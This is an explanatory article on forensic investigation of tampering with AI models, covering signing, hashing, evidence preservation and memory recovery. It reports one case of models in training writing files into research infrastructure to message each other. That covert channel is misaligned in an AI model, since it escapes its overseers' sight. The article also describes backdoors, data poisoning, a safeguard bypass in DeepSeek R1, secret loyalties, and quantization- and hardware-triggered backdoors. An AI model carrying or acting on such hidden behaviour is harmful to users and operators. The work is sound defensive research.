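# Forensics and attribution after tampering with AI model weights or training pipelines

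## What can be tampered with, and what must an investigator establish?

AI forensics is the investigation of AI systems after they have failed or caused harm. It takes its methods and standards from digital forensics, the older practice of recovering evidence from disks, phones and networks, and likewise aims for findings that can withstand a challenge in court. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) gave the field its first working definition. An investigation may have to look for tampering, which is an unauthorised or concealed change to a model, to the data or code that produced it, or to the systems that run it.

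Tampering with an ordinary program means changing instructions that people wrote and can read. A language model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, often billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that security tools can flag an altered line of code, whereas a poisoned training example becomes part of learned behaviour and may leave no obvious mark on the finished model.

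### Some basic terms

Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a huge collection, drawn largely from the public internet, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. Fine-tuning continues this process on smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as example answers written by people or ratings of the model's own answers. It turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. Everything after pre-training is commonly called post-training. The software also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, during training. These allow a crashed run to resume and give an investigator a dated record of the weights.

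Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. The weights are stored in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. People can share this correction, called an adapter, as a small separate file. They can also add it permanently to the weights, which leaves no separate file for an investigator to find.

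A hash is a short value computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, so if two hashes match, the files are, for practical purposes, identical. A match doesn't show that the file was clean when its publisher computed the hash. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance that the cyber agencies of eight countries issued in March 2026, warns that checking a download against its source misses any changes made before publication.

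A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model works normally and passes its usual tests. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) traces the concern to BadNets, a 2019 study showing that an attacker could distribute a backdoored image classifier and activate the backdoor later in someone else's system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists language model triggers that consist of particular words, a sentence structure, a meaning, a choice of language or a comment in program code.

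Many forensic tests on models yield a probability. When a test measures how similar two models are, the p-value is the chance that two unrelated models would score at least as high as the pair being tested. A p-value of 0.001 means that one unrelated pair in a thousand would. People often misread it as the chance that the two tested models are unrelated. The false positive rate is how often a test flags a clean model, and how much it matters depends on how rare tampering is. Suppose a test catches every altered model and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If ten of 10,000 models have been altered, the test flags those ten and about a hundred clean models, so any single flagged model is probably clean.

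### Where a change can enter

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. Tampering can occur and leave traces at any of these stages.

An attacker can tamper with training as early as the collection of public pre-training data, without any access to the developer's systems. Some publishers release a dataset as a list of web addresses, and NIST notes that whoever acquires one of the sites can change what later downloaders receive. Banerjee and Aarne report a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The text then went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could afterwards bypass the model's safety guardrails. The main evidence is the text itself,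 if the developer kept a copy of what it collected, or a mismatch with hashes that the dataset's publisher issued. The developer's access logs will contain no record of the attack, because nobody broke in. The text may also be a very small part of the training data, since a few hundred documents can be enough to affect a model.

Fine-tuning data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs an insider, except where a model learns from user feedback. An insider tends to leave more evidence, such as entries in access logs, a version history of the dataset, and often the trigger in plain text among the examples. But Banerjee and Aarne also describe a research attack, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter failed to identify the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect.

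Attackers can also tamper with training code and settings. Someone who controls the code can plant a backdoor without controlling the dataset, and NIST counts third-party libraries and even the random number generator among the parts at risk. The obvious places to look for evidence are the code's version history and a record of the exact software that ran, but these records can also be altered. *The Missing Half* (2026), a taxonomy of harmful things an AI system might do during training, includes system logs and recorded results among the possible targets, and gives the example of a results file edited to show 99% accuracy instead of 75%.

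An attacker who reaches the storage can edit saved weight files directly. Banerjee and Aarne treat this as a lesser threat because crude edits are easy to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise raises the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, above the curve that developers log during training. However, an edit that preserves ordinary performance would leave neither sign. Banerjee and Aarne do worry about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and replaces the genuine one with it. The clearest trace of a swap is a hash or signature that doesn't match, provided someone recorded the correct one beforehand.

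Distribution increases the number of possible suspects. Many models reach users through public hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a modified version of someone else's model, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* describes adapters with backdoors spreading as people merge and re-upload them. Scanning services look for malicious code that runs when a user loads the file but don't examine how the model behaves afterwards. An investigator can look at the uploading account, the timestamps and any differences from the original developer's file. The accompanying documentation is weaker evidence, because publishers rarely bind their claims about data, code and build environment cryptographically to the file, as Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) note in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. They also list forged provenance as a threat.

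An attacker can change how a deployed model behaves without altering the weights its developer released. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who pairs a benign model with an altered wrapper, the code that passes text to the model and back, and altered accompanying text files. Integrity checks seldom cover these text files. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) cites researchers who attacked phone apps by changing only the code that prepares images for the model. They succeeded with 81.56% of 320 apps, without knowing anything about the models inside. Because the hash of the weights still matches after such attacks, it doesn't reveal the tampering. The evidence is in old versions of the surrounding files and in records of who deployed them.

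Finally, an attacker can tamper with the memory of the running machine. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated an attack that flips bits in the memory of graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, and cut the accuracy of models by up to 80%. Flipped bits can also cause errors that are harder to notice. When many requests include the same instruction text, servers often store the intermediate results for that text once and reuse them. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) simulated single flipped bits in such a shared copy while an open model, Qwen3-8B, answered questions. Depending on the bit, about 38 to 40 in every thousand correct answers on a multiple-choice reasoning test became wrong, as did about three in every thousand on a trivia test. The wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes, and the server software never checks that memory. The model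 file on disk stays intact, and a restart erases the altered copy.

Some hardware does leave a record. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, passes on Nvidia's advice to monitor memory-error counts, unexpected resets and events in which the chip replaces a faulty row of memory. These records can be incomplete. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, researchers at the University of Toronto saw in August 2026 that the error correction had changed two errors to the wrong value without reporting them. It also reported 387 errors that it could not fix, so an attack of this kind would probably produce many error reports even if the bit flip that mattered went unrecorded.

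### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering by its aim. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve someone else's interests. They distinguish three kinds of subversion. Anyone who asks the model enough political questions can detect the first, a systematic political bias. The second is a backdoor, which stays dormant until its trigger appears, so an evaluation can miss it. They worry most about the third, a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model schemes on someone's behalf across many situations without needing a trigger.

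An investigator can use this division to decide where to look. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively straightforward to detect because it should lower measured performance. The flipped bits are an exception, because few monitoring systems would detect the loss of three right answers in a thousand on one server, and a benchmark on a fresh copy of the model would show no loss. Other exceptions may have gone unreported. Banerjee suspects survivorship bias in the record of sabotage operations generally, since victims are reluctant to publicise them and attackers have no reason to.

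How close secret loyalties are depends partly on how they are defined. Banerjee and Aarne count only models that can scheme on their own, and early in 2026 they judged that current models could not. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses a wider definition, which requires only that a model's outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Secret loyalties in this wider sense already exist, since according to the paper researchers can train them into open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and the resulting models can evade auditors who only ask them questions. The wider definition is more useful for forensics because an investigator can test for undisclosed favouritism without first establishing whether the model can scheme.

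### The questions, and the innocent explanation

Suspicion usually begins with behaviour, and it raises several questions that need separate answers:

- Did anything change? A hash that no longer matches settles this for a file. Odd behaviour only raises the question.
- What changed: data, code, weights, the wrapper, or the contents of memory?
- When? Dated checkpoints and logs can narrow the period.
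- By what route did the change get in?
- Who was responsible?
- Did they mean to do it?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers the next. An investigator may prove that a file differs from the released version without knowing what the difference does, or find the poisoned examples without learning who wrote them. Banerjee and Aarne list states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as possible attackers. The last is plausible, since OpenAI found in 2026 that models in training had written files into its research infrastructure to exchange messages with one another.

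There may have been no tampering. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, insist that the list of possible causes include a properly functioning model that produced a harmful output without any attack. They call this the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until evidence overturns it. Even a flipped bit may have an innocent cause, and Baggili and Behzadan mention cosmic rays as one.

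Three cases show that an accident can closely resemble tampering. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that crept in with no sign of which change had caused it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the cause was a reward signal used to train a "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes. An investigator would expect roughly the same pattern from a planted trait, with a narrow behaviour concentrated in one setting and persisting across generations of a model.

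The other two cases look more like sabotage. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain of worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company at first found the reports hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, but eventually found three separate infrastructure bugs. In spring 2026, users of its programming tool, Claude Code, reported very different symptoms over six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes these to three unrelated product changes that reached different groups of users at different times and did not affect the weights. In all three cases, the developer found the cause, and it had its own records to search.

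### Who can see what

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define three levels of access by what an investigator can obtain. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and records of how the model was developed. Grey-box access includes the deployed system's logs, the prompts in use, the documents the system could look up and its configuration, but not the weights or training data. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other externally visible behaviour. NIST uses the same terms to describe what an attacker knows, rather than what an investigator can obtain. Real cases don't always fit these levels neatly, as an investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the prompts.

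Their worked example is an invented financial firm whose AI assistant, bought from an outside provider, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has grey-box access, which means it can replay conversations and rule out some causes, such as a corrupted document in the assistant's library, but cannot look inside the model. The provider can search the fine-tuning data and find the poisoned examples. A regulator who arrives later sees only harmful outputs, and then learns the provider has already updated the model.

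The evidence closest to the incident, such as the contents of memory or the exact text the model received, disappears fastest and survives only if someone had arranged to record it. The weights and training data last far longer and usually reveal more about a cause, but the developer holds them, not the victim. An experiment described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* suggests how much this access matters. Researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model did not.

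Firms and regulators therefore depend on the provider's cooperation, and no standard procedure yet exists for obtaining it. The provider may also have an interest in what the investigation finds. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives among the possible insiders because senior leaders can often override security controls and may influence the internal review that follows.

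## How is evidence from an AI system preserved before it disappears?

Digital forensics has settled procedures for preserving evidence, and an AI investigation can borrow most of them. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) covers the early steps in more detail, explaining how to identify, collect, acquire and preserve potential evidence. It does not cover analysis or admissibility, according to the security standards reference site ISO27001security, so following it doesn't guarantee that a court will accept the evidence.

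The most concrete advice comes from an older document, Brezinski and Killalea's *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (2002), which tells system administrators to collect evidence first and analyse it later. They should copy the storage bit by bit, then make a second copy and analyse only that one, because analysis will almost certainly change the times at which files were last opened. Where feasible, they should also hash and sign what they collect. They should not shut the machine down until they have finished collecting, since a shutdown can destroy evidence and the attacker may have rigged it to destroy more. Unplugging the network cable is also risky, because some malicious programs wipe their traces when they lose the connection. The chain of custody should record who found each item, where and when they found it, who handled it, who held it and how it changed hands.

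All of this works for weights and datasets, which are ordinary files, though very large. In *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also apply the term "chain of custody" to the model's earlier history, including its version records, deployment logs and past updates. Other evidence from an AI system changes constantly or exists only briefly, so the order in which investigators collect it matters.

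### What disappears first

Brezinski and Killalea recommended starting with the shortest-lived evidence. On a typical computer of 2002 that meant the processor's registers and cache, then memory, temporary files, disks and finally archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a different order for AI systems, based on the stages of running and training a model. From the shortest-lived to the longest-lived, it runs:

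1. **Accelerator memory.** The graphics processor holds the model's intermediate results. New work may overwrite them within a single request, and recovering them usually requires monitoring that was already running.
2. **The assembled context.** This is the full text the model received, including the operator's instructions and any documents the system looked up. It vanishes with the request unless the server saves it.
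3. **Traffic in transit.** Requests, responses and an agent's calls to outside tools can be captured only as they pass.
4. **The host computer's memory.** Existing forensic tools can copy it, but they are poor at interpreting the data structures of AI software.
5. **Serving logs.** These are usually easy to recover if somebody switched logging on.
6. **The document store.** A system that looks things up draws on a collection that people keep editing, so a copy shows it at one moment only.
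7. **Agent records.** Some systems keep a lasting record of an agent's actions and accumulated memory.
8. **Checkpoints and weights.** These are stable, and whoever holds them can copy them easily.
9. **Training data and the pipeline's history.** This is the most stable evidence and often the most useful for questions of poisoning or origin.

The order is a proposal, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a body of real investigations. The order will also differ between systems. For instance, a log that a provider deletes after a week won't last as long as a document store that nobody edits.

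They use the term "volatility–reachability inversion" for the victim's lack of access to the longest-lasting evidence. Their rule is therefore that the victim should collect the most volatile evidence it can reach, without waiting for better evidence held by someone else. In their example of the financial firm with the misbehaving assistant, the firm freezes its document store and exports its logs with hashes and timestamps, while the provider copies and signs the weights and fine-tuning data.

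How much evidence survives depends on preparation. NIST advises organisations to keep backups for a set period, send logs to a secure central server, maintain a database of file hashes, and record the normal configuration of their systems. For an AI system, the records would also need to include the instructions in force, the sampling settings and the state of the document store. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically.

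### Which model gave this answer?

An outside investigator of a hosted model has no copy to re-examine years later, as they would with a copied disk, and the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model since the incident. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the regulator has only transcripts and whatever version name the provider reported.

They identify a missing tool they call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that would tie an observed output to the exact model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. These details matter because the same weights can behave differently under different instructions, and a provider may route two identical requests to different models. Without such a record, an investigator has to assume that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

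Signing the model file does not fill this gap, because a signature can show that a publisher released a particular file but not that the file produced a particular answer on a particular day. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say what the record should contain but not how to build it. A record produced by the provider alone would also need protection against the provider's staff, who may be among the suspects.

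Randomness makes the problem worse because language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same model can answer the same question differently. If an investigator replays a harmful prompt and gets a harmless reply, the provider may have changed the model, the document store may have changed, or the reply may have differed by chance. The investigator can't tell which from a single replay. For now, Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise outsiders to save timestamped transcripts with any version information, ask the provider for disclosure early, and present their findings as evidence about behaviour rather than its cause.

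### Documents first, model last?

Once the evidence is safe, the investigator must decide what to examine. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Forensic AI Life Cycle to guide this choice. It takes the steps from 20 existing descriptions of how organisations build AI systems and groups them by the traces they leave into seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration into a larger product, deployment, and use. The stages are deliberately unordered, because an investigator who has decided at which stage the crime happened may neglect evidence from the others.

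They then paired questions with artefacts, meaning the files, records and other traces that might answer them, and judged whether current methods were good enough. Of the 20 groups of pairs in their table, established techniques can analyse six, three need adapted techniques, and eleven need new ones. These are the groups that bear most on tampering:

| Question | Main artefacts | Techniques for analysis |
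|---|---|---|
| When did the abnormal behaviour first appear? | Test and audit results, user feedback, backups, version history | Established |
| Where did the data come from? | Access logs, network traces, payments, correspondence with sellers | Established |
| Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Deployment pipeline, packaged software, compressed model files | Established |
| What did the AI system do? | Outputs, tool records, logs, databases | Established |
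| What state was the data in on arrival? | Raw data, inspection records, access logs | Adapted |
| How did the data change during preparation? | Prepared and half-prepared data, processing code | Adapted; new where an AI system labelled or generated data |
| What effect would the data have on the model? | The data and the systems that produced it | New |
| Did someone change the training settings, and with what effect? | Settings, training metrics, checkpoints | New |
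| What is the model for, and what can it do? | Final model, checkpoints, model code | New |
| Which input led to the system's action? | Inputs, outputs, intermediate reasoning, logs | New |

Training datasets are too large for investigators to read in full, and Staeves and colleagues consider automatic anomaly detection too unreliable to replace reading. Developers still choose training settings largely by trial and error, so an odd setting is weak evidence of intent. Methods for explaining a model's outputs have unknown accuracy, so an expert witness would struggle to defend their results.

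Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators should usually begin with governance documents, audit results and version histories. These need no special techniques, and they often help date findings from other sources. They write that investigators currently often do best to treat the model itself as a last resort.

They tried the life cycle on one real case, the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. The public file of 44 items mentioned 30 AI-related artefacts. Some recorded what the car's software had detected, but many were policies and procedures, including hiring standards and a rule about phones. Ordinary documents were bound to be useful there, because the investigators were examining how a company and its safety driver had behaved rather than looking for a hidden change.

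Tampering is a less favourable case because an insider who alters a model may also alter the paperwork. Staeves and colleagues don't cover the deliberate destruction of evidence. A poisoned example that nobody noticed won't appear in any document either. In the auditing experiment described earlier, only the teams with the weights and training data succeeded. That is a reason not to leave the model until last, although the experiment doesn't separate what the weights contributed from what the data did.

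The advice to read the documents before the weights is sounder if it applies only to analysis, because investigators lack a reliable way to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers in its weight file. Copying and hashing the file is routine, and comparing the file before and after deployment can show whether someone replaced it. Investigators can therefore preserve the weights on the first day and analyse them after reading the documents.

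Existing techniques can obtain an AI system's files, but researchers had to build new tools to recover a model from the memory of a running machine. This qualifies another judgement by Staeves and colleagues, who found no artefact that would require a new technique to obtain. They reasoned that AI systems are programs and leave traces where other programs do.

### Recovering a model from memory

The copy of a model in memory may differ from the file its developer released. Some products keep training after they are sold. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which retrains on pictures of its user, so each device ends up with its own weights. Attackers can also plant a backdoor or flip bits directly in memory, as in the experiments on graphics processors described earlier. In all these cases, the hash of the released file would still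 match. Sometimes investigators can't get a usable file because it is encrypted or stored on a server in another country.

Stored weights come eighth in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's order, but the copy in use lasts only as long as the program that loaded it. Oygenblik and colleagues built a tool called AiP to recover that copy. It works as follows:

1. The investigator copies the computer's main memory, then immediately copies the graphics processor's memory using Nvidia's debugging software. The second step stops the AI program.
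2. AiP finds the program in the operating system's list of running processes. Most AI software uses the Python language, which tracks the objects a program has created, and AiP searches these for one with the structure of a model.
3. From that object it reads the name, shape and location of each layer. It then searches memory for matching blocks of weights and discards leftovers, such as blocks that the program had already released.
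4. On the graphics processor the weights are an unlabelled run of numbers. Main memory holds the address where each block begins, and the layer's shape gives its length. A layer of shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, for example, has 864 weights.
5. AiP builds an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's own machine and fills in the recovered numbers.

The researchers tested AiP on 30 models, mostly image classifiers, using three versions of each of the two most popular AI frameworks. It recovered every layer and weight of all 30, including models with 94.6 million weights. Recovery took from 74 seconds to just under six hours. Each rebuilt model scored exactly the same as the original on test data, which shows that the two behave alike on the test but not that every weight is identical.

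Oygenblik and colleagues then simulated a self-driving car whose sign-recognition model kept learning on the road. They fed 24 versions of the model batches containing 6% to 16% poisoned images, which taught them to misread signs carrying a trigger. After AiP recovered the models, a backdoor detector that inspects a model's internals flagged the right class of sign in all 24 and raised four false alarms. A detector limited to inputs and outputs missed every backdoor and took 41 to 58 hours per model, compared with about an hour and a half for the first detector. The manufacturer had tested the simulated car thoroughly before release, so its test reports and the original model would have shown no sign of the backdoor.

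Memory images can also show when a model was altered. In another experiment, the team took a memory image every five minutes during training and began adding poisoned pictures to the training data partway through. The trigger almost never worked on the model recovered from one memory image. In the next, it worked about 98% of the time for one type of model and every time for the other, while accuracy on normal pictures stayed the same. The backdoor remained after training returned to clean data. An investigator with such a series could narrow the change to a five-minute window, but few operators are likely to have one.

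Weights alone may not be enough to run a model, because developers often write their own code for some of its layers. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a second tool, ZEN, which also recovers this code. Python keeps a program's functions in memory in compiled form. ZEN collects these functions and keeps only those that the model's layers use. In one example, a drone's vision system, this reduced 59,054 functions to 342. ZEN then compares the result with a library of known models, picks the closest as the likely base, and modifies a working copy of it until it matches the recovered model.

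ZEN identified the right base and produced a working model in all 21 tests, which covered seven base models and 14 customised ones. The obvious alternative, exporting the recovered weights to a standard format, failed for 13 of the 14 customised models. The largest model tested was Llama 3, with eight billion weights. The evidence is weaker for the Llama models than for the image models, because the researchers judged the Llama models by reading their output on 100 text samples to see whether it made sense, and a slightly damaged model might pass. The correct base was always in the library, so the tests don't show how ZEN would handle a model whose base is missing from it.

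Both tools need a complete image of the machine's memory. Hardware memory encryption, which companies have good reasons to use, can prevent investigators from getting one. The tests also used machines with a single graphics processor. The largest commercial models run across many, and an investigator would have to capture the memory of all of them at the same moment. ZEN also needs an unaltered image, which an attacker who controls the operating system might falsify. Brezinski and Killalea warned in 2002 that investigators' own tools may not show them everything on a compromised machine.

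## Is this the file that was released?

Once investigators have preserved a model file, they can check whether it is the one the developer released by comparing its hash with the developer's. They need to get the developer's hash from a place the attacker could not have altered. A hash posted beside the download offers little protection, because anyone who can replace the model there can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key that lets anyone check a signature but not make one.

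### How a developer signs a model

A released model usually consists of many files. Besides the weights there are configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments the model reads. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers them all with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, describe the procedure:

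1. The signing software hashes every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model files unchanged.
4. If the developer uses Sigstore, a public signing service, the software also records the signature in a public log.

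To check a copy, a user verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If any hash differs, the check fails.

With Sigstore, developers don't have to guard a key for years. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate that ties a key to that account. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the user's software then checks both the certificate and an entry in a log called Rekor. People can add entries to the log but cannot remove them without being detected. An investigator can therefore learn which account signed a model, and roughly when, without relying on the developer's records.

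C2PA, a standard best known for recording the origin of photographs and videos, can also record what went into a model, which a signature on the finished model doesn't show. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as "ingredients" of a fine-tuned model or adapter, and the record can include a hash of each. It also suggests a record for every intermediate checkpoint that identifies the previous checkpoint and the training data. With a full set of these records, an investigator could check the files in order and find the first that doesn't match its recorded hash. But the developer writes the records, and a hash of a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained on it.

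### Who signs, and who checks?

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs every checkpoint of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, although IBM's *Signature verification* page calls the feature experimental. Google's security team has prototyped automatic signing of models uploaded to Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

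Before OMS, very few people signed models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 2.02 million commits, or saved changes, to models on Hugging Face in 2023. About 1,240 were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires signatures, developers signed 97.1% of files. The requirement probably explains most of the difference. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) found that companies' reasons for holding back when signing is voluntary include poor integration with existing tools and concern about revealing information in a public log.

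A signature protects only users who check it, and there seems to be no public count of how many downloads users verify. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, writes that checking on download "remains manual". He works on KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on clusters of machines, and has proposed that it check models automatically. Checking adds little time if the software hashes the model as it arrives. For a 140-gigabyte model, this added less than 0.1% to the download time, while hashing it afterwards increased the total from 37 minutes to 57.

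### One altered weight

Suppose someone changes one weight in a model that has seven billion, stored at two bytes each in a single 14-gigabyte file. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces the file to 256 bits, and about half of those bits will differ after the change, just as they would if someone had replaced the whole file. By comparing hashes, an investigator can tell that the file is not the signed one, but not which weight changed, when or why.

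With a reference copy, a program can easily find the changed weight by comparing the two files byte by byte. Without one, the manifest may help if it lists hashes for portions of the file, which CoSAI suggests for extremely large files to save time. If it lists a hash for each megabyte, all but one of the 14,000 portions will match, which narrows the search to about 500,000 weights.

The date of the change is harder to establish, because whoever altered the file could also have reset its timestamp. Records of past checks are better evidence. If the server verified the file at every load and kept the results, the change happened between the last success and the first failure. If nobody ever checked, a mismatch found today could date from any time since the file was created.

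A file's hash may differ from the released one for an innocent reason, such as a failing disk, an incomplete download or an undocumented update. The weights may not have changed at all. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) note that a popular tool for compressing models can write a file path from the user's computer into the finished file, so two people can produce identical weights in files with different hashes. To avoid this false alarm, Liu and Tsai hashed the weights separately from the file's metadata.

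### What can a match miss?

A match can't reveal tampering from before the developer signed the model. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature can't reveal changes made between training and signing. CoSAI recommends also signing at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model before publication. Neither signature helps if the attacker controlled the training machines, and Google (2025) promises users a trustworthy model only if the training infrastructure is uncompromised.

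An attacker with a stolen signing key can produce an altered model that passes every check. Short-lived certificates make a stolen key less useful, but the attacker might take over the developer's account instead. A developer who watches the public log may then notice a signature it never made. Someone who controls only the storage site needs no key to swap the current model for an older one that the developer signed. Kliukovkin therefore wants the check to cover the model's name and, where possible, its version, as well as the signer.

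Some files may be missing from the manifest. OMS can cover a whole release, but developers often leave out the templates that arrange a user's text for the model, because they expect to keep editing them. Attackers can then use the altered wrappers and text files described earlier. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would stop that attack, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. Users can also tell the verification software to skip files. IBM's instructions skip two items used for version control, which is reasonable, but an investigator relying on somebody else's successful check should find out which files it skipped.

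Finally, the model can change after the check. Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe verifies the files once, when the model server and the programs grouped with it start. A malicious program in that group could alter the files afterwards, and if only the model server restarts, it loads them again without a new check. CoSAI advises verifying immediately before loading, which leaves less time for tampering but can't reveal the changes in memory described earlier.

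### Compressed copies

People who run models on their own computers usually use compressed copies. The most common method, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a small set of values so that it takes fewer bits to store, for example four instead of 16. Often the developer signs the original and somebody else publishes the compressed copy. That person can sign the copy too, but the signature won't prove that the copy was made faithfully from the original. To establish that, an investigator has to repeat the compression and compare the results.

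Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for compressed models. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to make them. They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they matched one. They matched seven exactly once they had also worked out how the program rounded when multiplying and adding, and which parts of the model the publisher had stored at higher precision. They could not exactly regenerate the calibration file, which holds statistics used to guide the rounding, so a publisher has to supply it.

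Tampering is harder to detect when honest copies of a file can differ. Liu and Tsai estimated that about two million small, randomly placed edits to a model with 1.5 billion weights could pass for ordinary differences between machines. A more targeted set of edits changed the model's next word on two of three test prompts and also escaped their statistical tests. Reproducing the file exactly would expose both kinds of edit. Changing one compiler setting made nearly all the files they tested identical across two types of processor and had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they checked.

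Reproducing a file exactly doesn't help if the original was malicious. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once somebody compresses it. According to *ReQOR* (2026), the compressed model may insert content the attacker chose, refuse harmless requests, or comply with harmful ones it refused before compression. The original's signature is valid and the compression was done correctly, so both files pass their checks. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), tests of the uncompressed models did not reveal the planted behaviour, but the compressed ones confused friend with foe in up to 85% of cases.

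Compression alone is a less likely explanation for such a large change. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a systematic study in which 4-bit compression largely preserved a model's trustworthiness, although ordinary test scores could hide some risks. A sharp difference between the two versions is therefore a reason to investigate, and investigators should test the compressed file that people used.

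### The same weights on different hardware

Even a file with the right hash can behave differently on another machine. Computers round as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies between chips. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation whose exact answer is 1. One Nvidia chip returned about 0.99999994 and another about 0.99999905. Such differences rarely change an image classifier's answer, but an attacker can train a model so that its answer can depend on the chip.

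*Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, demonstrates this. The company's researchers put weight files with matching hashes on a Mac and on a server with an Nvidia A100 chip. They sent both models the same greeting through a coding agent that had permission to run commands. The model on the server replied politely, while the one on the Mac opened the calculator program. Nothing in the model's code checked which machine it was running on. The demonstration used one pair of machines, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how widely it would work.

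Möller and colleagues tested the effect more systematically, though on image classifiers. Using three models and five Nvidia devices, they made a chosen picture receive one label on one device and a different label on another. This worked in at least about 94% of attempts for every combination except one, where the two devices produced identical results. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. The attack became less reliable as they targeted more pictures with the same model, and it failed for larger sets.

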